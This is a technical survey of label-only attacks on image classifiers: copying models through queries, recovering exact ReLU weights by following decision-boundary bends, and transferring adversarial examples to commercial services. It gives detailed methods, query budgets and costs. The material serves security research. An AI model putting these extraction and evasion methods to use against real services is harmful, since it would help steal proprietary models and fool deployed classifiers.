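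The best versions of this attack, again with 30,000 labels, reached 83.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 50.1% on CIFAR-100, 68.2% on Caltech256 and 45.9% on CUB200. Random selection with the same number of labels gave 75.6%, 43.0%, 59.0% and 33.8%. The target models reached 92.2%, 61.4%, 78.4% and 77.1%, so the best copies had 80% to 90% of the target's accuracy on the first three datasets and 59% on CUB200's bird images. These figures don't show how much of the gap is due to the lack of confidence scores, because Jindal and colleagues used only labels throughout.

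### Attacks without real images

Some targets work on data that few outsiders have, such as medical scans. An attacker without suitable images could send random noise instead. When Lee and colleagues tried this, the target put most of the noise images in the same class, so their substitute learned to predict that class for every input.

A better approach uses the substitute to find inputs. *ES Attack* (Yuan, Ding and colleagues, 2020) first trains a substitute on the target's answers to noise. It then picks random score vectors, adjusts new images until the substitute gives those scores, queries the target on the new images, and retrains the substitute. As these steps repeat, the images gradually become useful for training, though they remain meaningless to people.

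To test a defence that they call "Top-1", Yuan and colleagues ran the attack on four models and found an average loss of only 2.86 points. The average hides large differences:

| Target model | All scores | Top class and its probability | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 93.2% | 88.8% | −4.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.8% | 69.6% | −11.2 |
| MNIST (digits) | 92.0% | 95.4% | +3.4 |
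| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 90.4% | 91.1% | +0.7 |

The small average is also weak evidence about label-only services, because this "Top-1" defence returned the top class together with its probability. The attacker divided the remaining probability equally among the other classes. Yuan and colleagues ran a test closer to hard labels on MNIST and KMNIST by rounding all scores to 0 or 1. This weakened the attack, but it still produced copies with over 80% accuracy.

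These attacks also used about 750 million queries to copy the CIFAR-10 model, which Yuan and colleagues priced at $187,500 on Amazon, and about 120 million, or $30,000, for each of the other models. They considered this cheap compared with hiring experts and collecting data, but even a rate limit of a million queries a day would make the CIFAR-10 attack take about two years.

Other early attacks trained a second network, called a generator, to turn random numbers into images on which the target and the substitute disagreed. To improve the generator, the attacker made small changes to an image and measured how the target's scores changed. This fails when the target returns only labels, because a small change rarely alters the label.

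Sanyal, Addepalli and Babu (2022), in *Towards Data-Free Model Stealing in a Hard Label Setting*, avoided the problem by using the substitute in place of the target when training the generator. The attacker can compute exactly how the substitute responds to any change, without a query. Their attack has three parts:

- A generator first learns to imitate a stock of images. These can be photographs of unrelated things, or computer-drawn triangles, rectangles and ellipses on plain backgrounds.
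- The target labels the generated images, and the substitute trains on the labels.
- The generator then changes so that the substitute's predictions cover all the classes evenly, while a third network penalises images that no longer resemble the original stock.

The second and third steps alternate until the budget runs out. Covering the classes evenly matters more with labels than with scores, because a class that is never the top prediction does not appear in the answers at all. This part of the attack added about six points of accuracy.

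Sanyal and colleagues used 8 million labels to copy a CIFAR-10 model that was 95.6% accurate. Their copy reached 84.5% accuracy when the attack started from only drawn shapes, and 92.1% when it started from photographs in 40 unrelated classes. A version of the attack that used scores and 20 million queries reached 91.2% with shapes and 94.0% with photographs, so withholding the scores lowered the copy's accuracy by about two points when the attacker had suitable photographs. An older attack that used scores, and needed 20 million queries to estimate the target's responses, had reached 88.1% without real images. The label-only attack came within four points of that with less than half the queries.

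With 10 million labels from a CIFAR-100 model of 78.5% accuracy, the substitute reached 72.8% accuracy when the generator started from CIFAR-10 photographs but only 43.6% when it started from drawn shapes. As in the tests with natural images, the choice of query images mattered more when there were more classes.

The budget fell even more sharply compared with ZSDB3KD, an earlier label-only method that used 4 billion queries. At the price Yuan and colleagues assumed, 4 billion queries would cost $1 million and 8 million would cost $2,000, which many thieves could afford. The number of queries is still a serious obstacle if the service limits them, because at 5,000 a day, 8 million queries would take more than four years on one account.

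### Unstable copies

Later researchers have mostly tried to make each generated image more informative. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes several label-only methods, including DFHL-RS, which generates examples near the decision boundary and reuses them to reduce the number of queries. Another, DisGUIDE, trains several substitutes at once and trains the generator to produce images on which their predictions differ.

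Nguyen, Le and Le-Khac (2025), in *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction*, found that the substitute's accuracy can swing widely during training. When they ran DisGUIDE against a CIFAR-10 model, the substitute's accuracy was 51.4% after 7.4 million queries and 74.1% after 8.8 million. The swings happen because the generator keeps changing the kind of images it produces, and the substitute partly forgets what it learned from earlier ones. An attacker without real test images can't measure the substitute's accuracy, and so can't tell when to stop training.

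The MetaDFME attack uses only labels and trains its generator to keep some features of its images constant between rounds. Its copies were up to 10.3 points more accurate than DisGUIDE's, and their accuracy was much steadier. Reporting the best accuracy a copy reached at any time during an attack can therefore overstate the accuracy a thief would get, particularly for the older generator-based methods.

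### Images from a diffusion model

Attackers no longer have to train their own image generator, because diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion can produce realistic images from the names of the target's classes. In *Explore the Vulnerability of Black Box Models via Diffusion Models*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2025) generated 200,000 images per data set from prompts of the form "a photo of a church". They used the class name in each prompt as the image's label, so they could train a substitute before querying the target. They then queried the target once for each of some of the images and continued training the substitute on the target's outputs.

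One of the most recent direct comparisons tested this with both labels and scores at equal budgets. The table includes ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Target model | Queries | Accuracy of the target | Copy from labels | Copy from scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 81.5% | 88.8% |
| ImageNette | 1,000 | 92.3% | 70.0% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 150,000 | 79.9% | 60.5% | 72.3% |
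| Tiny ImageNet | 200,000 | 64.6% | 46.0% | 58.5% |

On these four models, withholding the scores lowered the attacker's results by 7 to 14 points. DisGUIDE, by contrast, did little better than guessing when Shi and colleagues held it to the same query limits. A modest query limit can therefore stop an attacker who trains a generator from scratch without stopping one who starts with a diffusion model.

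Much of the substitutes' accuracy came from the generated images. Before any queries, the substitute reached 80.6% on CIFAR-10 and 45.5% on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, 5,000 labels added only about one percentage point, while 5,000 score vectors added eight. With 200,000 labels, the substitute reached 87.9%, still slightly below the result from 5,000 score vectors. By these figures, a score vector would be worth about 40 labels, but the paper also gives 87% for 5,000 labels in one place, which would make the advantage much smaller.

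These results complicate both premises. The scores clearly helped, so the second premise has some support even in recent work. But an attacker who wants an accurate classifier for common objects can get most of that accuracy without querying the target, and changing the service's output does not affect that part of the attack. The labels helped more on CIFAR-100, where 150,000 of them raised accuracy by 15 points. At the 2018 prices, they would have cost between $150 and $1,500.

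Thesia and Suthar (2026), in *DiMEx*, use Stable Diffusion with even fewer queries. They search the internal codes from which it generates images, rather than writing prompts, to find images that are ambiguous to the target. With 2,000 queries, their substitute agreed with an SVHN model on 52.1% of images, over 16 points more than attacks that train a generator from scratch. They describe the service as returning only labels, but the search looks for images whose predicted probabilities have high entropy, meaning that they are spread over several classes. A hard label puts all the probability on one class, so its entropy is always zero and couldn't guide the search. The result therefore doesn't show what an attacker could do with 2,000 labels.

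Label-only attacks have also moved beyond images. *Dagger* (2026) targets graph neural networks, which classify items, such as accounts in a social network, partly by their connections. Earlier attacks on these models often assumed that the attacker had much or all of the training graph, even when the service returned scores. *Dagger* assumes that the attacker receives only hard labels, lacks access to the full graph and has a query budget of 5% of the training graph.

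## Recovering exact weights from labels

The substitute models described so far imitate the target's answers but have different weights. An attacker who recovered the weights themselves could predict the target's label for any input without sending another query. Such attacks have existed for years against services that return logits. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports that four earlier papers on these attacks described returning only labels as a defence. On this view, labels would hide the weights completely, so more queries wouldn't help the attacker. This is the strongest form of the third premise, and it has turned out to be false, although the attacks that disprove it still require a lot of resources and work only on small networks.

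Cryptographers did much of this work. They treat the weights as a secret key and the service as a machine that encrypts whatever the attacker sends. Guessing the key is hopeless because a network with m 64-bit parameters has 2^(64m) possible settings. But a network is far more predictable than a cipher. A small change to a network's input usually changes the logits by a small and regular amount, whereas changing one bit of a cipher's input scrambles the output.

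### Why logits give the weights away

Each ReLU unit, or neuron, is active when the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias is positive. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs zero. As long as no neuron switches state, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds, so the logits change linearly with the input. The network is therefore piecewise linear, with a single linear formula for each region of input space where the same neurons are active.

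Suppose an attacker varies one input value x, and the cat logit exceeds the dog logit by 5 + 2 × max(0, x − 3). The gap stays at 5 until x reaches 3, then rises to 5.2 at x = 3.1 and 5.4 at x = 3.2. An attacker who sees the logits notices this corner at x = 3 and learns that a neuron switches on there. Each corner gives an equation for one neuron's weights, and enough corners determine all the weights.

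An attacker who sees only labels usually gets the same label, such as "cat", on both sides of the point where a neuron switches. The label changes only where the two highest logits tie, which usually happens elsewhere, so a single label change gives no direct information about the neurons.

### Bends in the decision boundary

The shape of the decision boundary reveals something about the network's weights. Within a region of input space where no neuron switches on or off, the logits are linear, so the inputs where two of them tie form a flat piece, which is a straight line if there are two input dimensions and a plane if there are three. The boundary bends where it enters another region, because a neuron switches there and changes the linear formula. Carlini and colleagues call a point on such a bend a dual point, because it lies on both the decision boundary and the surface where a neuron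 switches. An attacker can find dual points from labels alone by following the boundary until it changes direction.

For example, a network with two inputs, x and y, might have a first-layer neuron that computes max(0, x + 2y − 6). This neuron switches between inactive and active along the line x + 2y = 6. If the attacker finds that this neuron makes the decision boundary bend at (2, 2) and (−6, 6), they can recover the line, because only one line passes through both points. The attacker then knows that the weight of y is twice that of x and that the bias is −6 times the weight of x.

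The attacker has to know which bends belong to the same neuron. With two inputs, a neuron switches on or off along a line, so the attacker needs a third bend to check for a match, since any two points lie on some line. With more inputs, each bend reveals more. With three, for example, the neuron switches at a plane, and the decision boundary folds along a line in that plane. The attacker measures the boundary's tilt on each side of the fold and calculates the line where the two sides meet. Two such lines from the same neuron lie in a common plane, which gives the neuron's weights, while lines from different neurons almost never share a plane.

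The same test works for images. In a network with 3,072 inputs, each dual point gives a flat 3,070-dimensional space inside the 3,071-dimensional surface where the neuron switches. If two of these spaces together cover all but one direction, they belong to the same first-layer neuron, and the remaining direction is that of its weights. The papers call the recovered vector the neuron's signature. It equals the weights multiplied by an unknown number, whose size doesn't matter because the next layer can compensate for it.

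Neurons in the second layer are harder to recover because the surface in input space where one of them switches bends wherever a first-layer neuron switches. Once the attacker knows the first layer, they can calculate its output at every dual point and apply the same geometric method to those outputs, where the surface is flat. The attack therefore recovers the network one layer at a time.

The attacker learns less from each dual point in the deeper layers. Many neurons in the previous layer output zero at any given input, so the attacker learns nothing there about the weights applied to those outputs. The attacker needs enough different dual points for every neuron in the previous layer to be active at least once. Carlini and colleagues found that a few thousand were enough for early layers, while later layers could require millions.

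### Finding the active side

A neuron's signature does not determine its sign, meaning the side of its surface on which it is active. In the example, max(0, x + 2y − 6) and max(0, 6 − x − 2y) both switch between active and inactive at the line x + 2y = 6, but at (10, 10) the first outputs 24 and the second outputs 0. The attacker has to find the sign of every neuron in a layer before moving to the next. Trying every combination would take 2^256 attempts for a layer of 256 neurons.

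With logits, the attacker can compare how fast the output changes on the two sides. It tends to change faster on the active side because the neuron's own value is changing too. Carlini and colleagues found a substitute that needs only labels. From a dual point, the attacker follows the decision boundary in both directions until a neuron in a later layer switches and the boundary bends again. Later neurons receive faster-changing inputs on the active side, so they usually switch after a shorter distance there.

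Later neurons only tend to change faster on the active side. In Carlini and colleagues' network, they changed about 1.2 times as fast there in the second and third layers, so a single comparison can easily misidentify the active side. The attacker therefore compares distances at many dual points and takes a majority vote. If each comparison is right 65% of the time, about 100 are enough for 99% confidence, but at 55% the attacker needs about 1,000.

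### From four neurons to 832

The first attack to recover weights from labels, by Chen and colleagues in 2024, did not have this method for finding signs. It measured the direction of the boundary at many points, which gives the linear formula of each region up to scale. For a network with n hidden neurons, every weight can be calculated from the formulas of n + 1 particular regions. Labels don't show which region a point belongs to, so the attack tried every combination of points and tested whether the resulting network agreed with the target.

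If the n neurons are spread over k hidden layers, the attack takes roughly n × 2^(n² + n + k) calculations. Four neurons in one layer require about 8 million calculations, while ten neurons in two layers require about 5 × 10^34, which is too many to perform. The researchers therefore tested networks with at most four hidden neurons. Some of these had 100,000 parameters, but only because they had 25,120 or more inputs, each with a weight for every first-layer neuron. The attack took about 107 million queries on the largest of the randomly generated networks. It also assumed a single output and therefore two classes.

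Carlini and colleagues' method, published later the same year, works with any number of classes and takes polynomial time, so the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of multiplying with each added neuron. They tested it on a network trained on CIFAR-10, with 832 neurons in four hidden layers, and reported recovering all 935,370 parameters. As before, the network is smaller than its parameter count suggests, because 84% of the parameters are in the first layer. It classified only 52% of test images correctly, which is typical for this simple design.

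The experiment showed that each step works, but an outsider could not have carried it out. The researchers used the network's internals to calculate the tilt of the boundary, which an outsider would have to measure with many queries. When attacking each layer, they assumed that all previous layers had been recovered perfectly. They also gave the sign step its dual points and boundary directions in advance. Under these conditions, the signatures were usually accurate to at least 18 bits (about one part in 260,000), and all the signs were correct. The paper gives no total number of queries.

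The researchers also left out the time needed to sort dual points by neuron, which they expected to take weeks if done naively. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), one of whom also worked on the 2024 attack, timed a sample and estimated in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that sorting 100,000 dual points for the first layer would take about 826,000 hours, or 94 years. Their method calculates an approximate weight vector from each dual point and checks whether two such vectors are nearly parallel, which is much faster than comparing whole spaces. They recovered the first layer's signatures this way in 6.4 hours, although they too used the network's internals to find the dual points.

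They then used only labels to recover signatures from a smaller network trained on MNIST, with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons each. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion. For the third, 4.9 billion queries recovered signatures for only 26 of the 64 neurons. A polynomial bound doesn't show how much harder the next layer will be in practice.

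Carlini and colleagues later added a complete label-only attack to their paper, but they tested it on a network built for the purpose. According to Ito and colleagues, the network had three hidden layers of 32 neurons, with weights at right angles to one another and biases set so that each neuron was active for about half of the inputs. This arrangement makes the signs much easier to find, and training does not normally produce it.

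### Neurons that never switch

An attacker can find a neuron's surface only if some inputs make the neuron active and others make it inactive. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, examined neurons that almost never switch between the two. A neuron that is always inactive, which they call dead, contributes nothing, so the attacker can leave it out. A persistent neuron is always active and affects every later layer, but it never bends the decision boundary.

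The researchers trained networks with 20 layers, mostly 256 neurons wide, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures. Test accuracy averaged 94.7% on MNIST and 84.8% on Fashion-MNIST. When the researchers fed the networks random noise, the rarest switches became exponentially rarer with depth.

The number of dual points found for each neuron was roughly proportional to 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the neuron is active. By this formula, a neuron that is inactive for one input in a thousand yields about 250 times fewer dual points than one inactive half the time. If the rarest switches between active and inactive become exponentially rarer with depth, the number of queries needed to observe them grows exponentially too, and no number of queries is enough for a neuron that never switches.

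Ignoring a persistent neuron doesn't work either. When the researchers left one out of the ninth layer, the signatures they recovered in the tenth layer pointed in slightly wrong directions. Using more dual points reduced this error at first, but then it levelled off. The remaining error would carry into every later layer. Carlini and colleagues' method is therefore polynomial only if all the neurons that matter switch often enough, which becomes less likely as networks get deeper.

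Ito and colleagues propose a remedy called cross-layer extraction, which uses the fact that an always-active neuron is a linear formula. Suppose a neuron computes max(0, 3x + 10), where x comes from the previous layer and always lies between −1 and 1. The sum is always positive, so the neuron always outputs 3x + 10. If a neuron in the next layer multiplies this output by 2, it receives 6x + 20. The attacker can find this combined formula from the bends that the later neuron causes. They can't tell whether the original weights were 3 and 2 or 6 and 1, but both pairs produce the same labels.

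When a layer has several persistent neurons, the attacker finds several different mixtures of their weights, which together are enough to reproduce the neurons' effect. In tests on networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer, the recovered mixtures matched the true weights almost exactly. The copy remains correct unless an input switches a neuron that the attacker assumed was permanently active or dead. If each of n such neurons switches with probability at most ε, the chance of an error on one input is at most n × ε.

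This restores the theoretical attack for deep networks, but the tests assumed the attacker had dual points with no measurement error. For this reason, the researchers call both their attack and Carlini and colleagues' original "entirely theoretical".

### The first complete attacks on trained networks

Ito and the same two colleagues removed that assumption in 2026. They carried out the whole attack on trained networks with several hidden layers using only labels. Attacks that use logits had first done this earlier that year, so withholding the logits delayed the result by a few months.

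Their main advance was a better way to find signs. Following the boundary to the next bend is difficult in practice, because a small measurement error can look like a bend and a large step can miss a real one. The new method uses only measurements that the attacker already has. Let v be the direction at right angles to the boundary on one side of a dual point, and w the neuron's weights translated back to the input. The two sides are related by

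v(active) = v(inactive) + β × w

where β is a number that varies from one dual point to another. The neuron's weights contribute to the direction only on the active side. That direction therefore tends to line up more closely with the signature, either with it or against it, and the attacker can calculate how closely at every dual point.

In an idealised layer of d neurons, after correcting for how earlier layers stretch the input, the cosine of the angle between the two directions has a variance of about 2/d on the inactive side and 6/d on the active side. About 45 dual points are enough to distinguish the two variances reliably. In a test that gave both methods perfect measurements, on a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 50 dual points per neuron gave the correct sign for 506 of 510 neurons, while following the boundary gave it for 337.

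The complete attack also has to reject false signatures. In deep layers, dual points from different neurons can pass the test for belonging to the same neuron, and the attacker may mistake a piece of the decision boundary for a neuron's surface. The researchers checked each candidate signature by looking for a new bend where the signature implied there should be one. They also used cross-layer extraction to recover individual weights that they could not observe directly.

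They attacked four networks, each with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 16 neurons:

| Training data | Hidden layers | Queries | Agreement on random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 98.48% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 5.3 billion | 100.00% |
| MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6 | 106 billion | 99.74% |

Nearly all of the queries went into collecting dual points. The attack collected 20,000 of these points for each smaller network and 400,000 for each larger one. Each point took about 265,000 queries, because the attacker has to measure the tilt of the boundary separately for each of the 784 inputs, on both sides of the bend. With the dual points collected, recovering each smaller network took less than five minutes of computation. The larger networks needed 20 times as many queries, although their two additional layers added only 544 parameters to about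 13,500.

The agreement figures come from 100,000 random-noise inputs, not pictures of digits or clothes. The recovered weights had errors below one part in 100,000, so the copies probably also agree with their targets on most pictures. But the attack skipped neurons that were active for at most 1% of the noise inputs. It skipped three in the larger MNIST network and one in the larger Fashion-MNIST network, and real images might activate these neurons more often. The smaller MNIST network had no such neurons, so its 1.5% disagreement must have another cause, probably numerical error.

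None of the four networks had a persistent neuron, so no complete attack on a trained network has used the remedy for such neurons. That remedy matters most for deeper networks.

### Convolutional networks

Most image classifiers are not fully connected like these. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image, so thousands of neurons in a layer can share the same few weights. Pooling then shrinks the result by keeping the average or the maximum of each small patch. The network is still piecewise linear, but with max pooling its formula also changes when a different neuron in a patch has the largest output.

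According to Chen and colleagues' 2026 paper, Sun and colleagues developed the first label-only attack on convolutional networks. It worked on a version of LeNet-5, a small network with two convolutional layers, that used average pooling. The attack on the second layer took about 5.4 billion queries and 191 hours.

Chen and colleagues then attacked a version with max pooling. Earlier methods sorted dual points by neuron, which requires at least two points from the same neuron. Because neurons in a convolutional layer share their kernels, Chen and colleagues could instead combine dual points from different neurons that use the same kernel. Their attack recovered both convolutional layers, which contain 2,550 weights, with 2.1 billion queries in 12.7 hours. The largest error in any parameter was about one part in 10^11. The attack did not include the fully connected layers that follow.

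This result can be compared directly with an earlier attack that recovered the same two layers using about 164 million queries that returned logits. The label-only attack needed about 13 times as many queries, a smaller increase than the factors of 20 to 100 that Tramèr and colleagues measured for much simpler models in 2016. The two attacks use different methods, so the factor of 13 reflects progress in attack design as well as the information in each answer. It still suggests that the difficulty of exact extraction comes mostly from the task itself rather than from the lack of scores.

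### Conditions at a real service

These attacks require the attacker to be able to send any real numbers as input, including negative pixel values and differences far too small to see. Commercial services give their customers much less freedom. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so its smallest step on a scale from 0 to 1 is about 0.004, while the 2024 attack by Chen and colleagues located the boundary to within 10^−12 or less. For a network with 2,048 inputs and four neurons, making their search 100 times coarser, from 10^−14 to 10^−12, increased the bound on the copy's output error about 1,000 times, from 0.00008 to 0.07. A service that accepts only standard image files, or that resizes and compresses them, would therefore be much harder to attack in this way.

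The attacks also need the target to compute with high precision, usually 64-bit. Many deployed networks use 16 or 8 bits to save time and memory. Rounding to so few bits creates many tiny steps in the decision boundary, which an attacker could mistake for bends.

The attacks also commonly assume that the attacker knows the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. Cross-layer extraction relaxes this slightly, since it can reveal how many neurons in a layer are persistent or dead, but the attacker still starts from a known design. This is realistic if a company has adapted a published network, but less so if it designed its own. The attacks also depend on sharp bends in the decision boundary, which come from ReLU units and max pooling. Many newer networks use smooth functions such as GELU instead, so their decision boundaries curve gradually and have no dual points in the sense used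 here.

Even if a service met all these conditions, the attacker would have to pay for the queries. The table assumes Amazon's 2016 price and response time, with queries sent one after another.

| Target model | Recovered | Queries | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four neurons, 25,120 inputs, untrained | Everything | 107 million | $10,700 | 4 months |
| LeNet-5 with max pooling | Convolutional layers | 2.1 billion | $209,000 | 7 years |
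| MNIST network, 4 hidden layers | All 64 hidden neurons and the output layer | 5.3 billion | $530,000 | 17 years |
| MNIST network, 6 hidden layers | 93 of 96 hidden neurons and the output layer | 106 billion | $10.6 million | 335 years |

An attacker could shorten these times by sending many queries at once, unless the service limits each account. Future attacks are also likely to need fewer queries. Ito and colleagues say that collecting dual points is the step that most needs improvement, and the label-only attack on LeNet-5 already used fewer than half as many queries as the one before it. An operator therefore can't rely on returning only labels to hide the weights of a small ReLU network that accepts unrestricted numerical inputs and unlimited queries.

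For most attackers, however, recovering exact weights is not worth the effort. A small digit classifier takes little compute to train from scratch, and the substitute that Lee and colleagues trained on labels alone agreed with its target on 96% of digit images after 19,200 queries. Recovering the exact weights of the smaller MNIST network required 5.3 billion queries.

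## Adversarial examples carried over from a substitute model

Exact extraction takes billions of queries even for small networks, but an attacker who only wants to fool the target needs much less than an exact copy. A transfer attack can work if the attacker can use the substitute to find small changes to an input that would push the target towards a wrong answer. The second premise, that attacks need the withheld scores, is therefore weaker for transfer attacks than for attacks that recover weights.

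### Why an example made on one model fools another

An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate its gradient at any input. For an image, this is a list of how fast the loss would rise if each pixel became slightly brighter. The loss is the cross-entropy for the correct class, so raising it makes the correct answer less likely. The fast gradient sign method uses only the sign of each entry:

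altered image = original image + ε × sign(gradient)

On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, an ε of 0.1 makes every pixel 0.1 brighter or darker, whichever raises the loss. Two related methods, BIM and PGD, take several smaller steps and recalculate the gradient after each one.

In a transfer attack, the attacker calculates the gradient on the substitute and hopes the target's gradient points in a similar direction. It often does, because the two models have learned the same task. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) gives the example of two logistic regression models trained on separate sets of handwritten 3s and 7s. They learn similar weights, so changes to an image that fool one model also tend to fool the other.

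Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, calculated how much of an attack survives the move to another model. If the attacker alters the input by a small total distance ε, in the direction of the substitute's gradient, the target's loss rises by approximately

ε × size of the target's gradient × cosine of the angle between the two gradients

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the target's gradient is (3, 4) and ε is 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so an attacker with the target's own weights can raise the loss by 0.5. A substitute with a gradient of (4, 3) has a cosine of 0.96 with the target's gradient, and the attack raises the loss by 0.48. If the substitute's gradient is (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and the attack doesn't raise the loss. If the cosine is 0.5, the attacker can compensate by doubling the size of the change, as long as the linear approximation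 still holds.

The formula doesn't use the size of the substitute's gradient. This matters for a label-only service because the scale of the logits is the only thing that labels always hide. In a two-class model, doubling every logit changes the size of the gradient but not its direction, so a transfer attacker doesn't need to know the scale.

The formula also explains why an inaccurate substitute can be useful. Its gradients need to be right only near the inputs the attacker wants to alter. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler substitutes generally produced more transferable examples than complex ones. The loss of a complex model can rise and fall erratically as the input changes, so an attack may stop at a local maximum that the target's loss doesn't have. Examples also transfer better if the attacker keeps altering the input until the substitute misclassifies it with high confidence,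 instead of stopping just across the decision boundary.

The attack can work even when the target has no gradients. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have none, but in tests on handwritten digits, adversarial examples made on other kinds of model fooled them easily. One tree classified an image as an 8 if a certain pixel's value was above 0.002, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028.

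### Attacks on commercial services with labels alone

The first transfer attacks on commercial services needed only predicted labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, assumed that the attacker had only a small set of images and didn't know the target's architecture or training data.

The attacker begins with about 100 images, asks the target to label them, and trains a substitute. The attacker then makes a new image from each one by moving every pixel by 0.1 in the direction given by the sign of the substitute's gradient for the assigned label. The target labels the new images, and the attacker retrains the substitute on the whole collection. Each round doubles the collection, so six rounds turn 100 images into 6,400. The new images lie in directions in which the substitute's output changes quickly, where the target's labels are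 most useful for training it. When the researchers queried the target with random noise instead, the substitutes failed to learn.

The researchers first attacked MetaMind, a service that returned only labels. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images, and MetaMind trained a digit classifier with 95% accuracy without revealing its design. They built one substitute starting from 150 MNIST test images and another starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The substitutes were only 81.2% and 67.0% accurate, respectively. With ε set to 0.3, which left the digits readable, MetaMind's model misclassified 84.2% of the adversarial examples from the first substitute and 78.7% of those from the second.

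The researchers then attacked digit classifiers trained by Amazon and Google. Amazon's classifier returned probabilities as well as labels, but the researchers used only the labels. The table gives the share of altered images that the target misclassified.

| Queries | Amazon, logistic regression substitute | Amazon, neural network substitute | Google, logistic regression substitute | Google, neural network substitute |
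|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 96.2% | 87.4% | 88.9% | 84.5% |
| 2,000, with better selection | 95.8% | 95.7% | 97.7% | 91.6% |
| 6,400 | 96.4% | 96.8% | 92.1% | 97.2% |

In the 2,000-query runs, the attacker stopped doubling the collection after three rounds and altered only a random sample of it in each later round. The attacker also reversed the direction of the alterations from time to time.

These attacks were very cheap, since 800 labels cost eight cents at Amazon's 2016 price. Tramèr and colleagues had used about 135 times as many labels to copy small neural networks from labels alone, but their copies had to agree with the target on almost every input, which is much harder than finding inputs that fool it.

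The results are weaker evidence about modern services. Amazon's model was a logistic regression with 92% accuracy, so about 8% of the test images would have counted as successful attacks without any alteration. Papernot and colleagues also didn't test a substitute trained without querying the target, so their figures don't show how much the target's labels contributed to the attack's success.

### How much the substitute's accuracy matters

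*Extracting Cloud-based Model with Prior Knowledge* (2023) states the usual expectation that a high-fidelity substitute should produce transferable examples because its decision boundary is similar to the target's. Papernot and colleagues doubted that a substitute's accuracy was a good predictor of how well its examples would transfer. In their tests on a classifier for 43 kinds of traffic sign, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71%.

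Their tests on digits suggest the opposite. They trained nine substitutes with different architectures, and the more accurate ones mostly produced more transferable examples. The least accurate substitute (69%) fooled the target with 47% of its examples, and the most accurate (83%) with 76%. Across all nine, the correlation between accuracy and transfer is about 0.9. The three least accurate networks were the only ones without convolutional layers, so their design may explain both their accuracy and their transfer rates.

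At any given pixel, the gradients of two unrelated models should have the same sign about half the time. The gradients of the substitute and the target had the same sign more often than that, especially at the pixels that mattered for recognising the digit, and the agreement grew as the attacker collected more labels. Substitutes whose gradient signs matched the target's at fewer pixels produced adversarial examples that transferred less often.

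Yuan and colleagues later tested whether adversarial examples transferred from the substitutes that ES Attack had trained on scores. Their copy of one CIFAR-10 model was only 80.8% accurate, yet all the adversarial examples made on it fooled the target. Their copy of another CIFAR-10 model was 84.6% accurate, and 93.6% of its examples fooled the target. An attacker can therefore fool a target reliably with a copy that is too inaccurate to be a good product.

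### Labels and scores compared

*DaST* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2020) trained substitutes both on labels and on scores. Like other early generator-based attacks, it needs no real images. Its generator has a separate branch for each class, so that every class appears in the training data.

The researchers attacked an MNIST model, a CIFAR-10 model and an example digit classifier hosted on Microsoft Azure. For comparison, they also made adversarial examples on a network that had never received answers from the target. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they trained this network on the target's own training images. The table shows success rates for BIM only on images that the target had originally classified correctly.

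| Target | Substitute trained on scores | Substitute trained on labels | No queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.4% | 64.6% | 85.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.7% | 28.4% | 59.2% |
| Azure digit classifier | 96.4% | 98.4% | 66.3% |

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, withholding the scores lowered the attacker's success rate by more than 30 percentage points. This is the best evidence here for the second premise. The success rate also fell with the other methods the researchers tried for making adversarial examples, though the drop was smaller with the simplest, the fast gradient sign method, on CIFAR-10 (from 39.6% to 22.7%).

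On Azure, the substitute trained on labels did better than the one trained on scores. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since the target was a simple model and its scores gave the substitute too much detail to imitate. But the label-only attack also used far more data. Its success rate levelled off after about 20 million queries, compared with 2 million for the attack with scores. At Amazon's 2016 price, the label-only queries would cost $2,000 and the queries with scores $200.

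The experiment therefore keeps the target the same but lets the number of queries vary. The researchers ran each attack until it stopped improving, so the MNIST and CIFAR-10 results suggest that more labels would not have closed the gap for this method. The results don't show what a better method could do with the same labels. DaST depends especially on scores because it uses the target's answers to train both the generator and the substitute.

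The loss in transfer followed the loss in accuracy in direction but not in size. Zhou and colleagues did not report fidelity, but the three targets were accurate enough for the substitutes' accuracy to serve as a rough guide:

| Target | Accuracy with scores | Accuracy with labels | Change in accuracy | Change in transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 84.0% | −13.9 points | −31.8 points |
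| CIFAR-10 | 25.2% | 20.4% | −4.8 points | −31.3 points |
| Azure digit classifier | 79.4% | 90.8% | +11.4 points | +1.9 points |

The CIFAR-10 result is the strangest. Both substitutes were nearly useless as classifiers, since guessing would give 10% accuracy, yet the one trained on scores fooled the target as often as a network trained on the target's own data. Architecture mattered even more than whether the substitute was trained on labels or scores. Using a substitute from the same family of networks as the target raised the success rate with scores from 59.7% to 93.1%.

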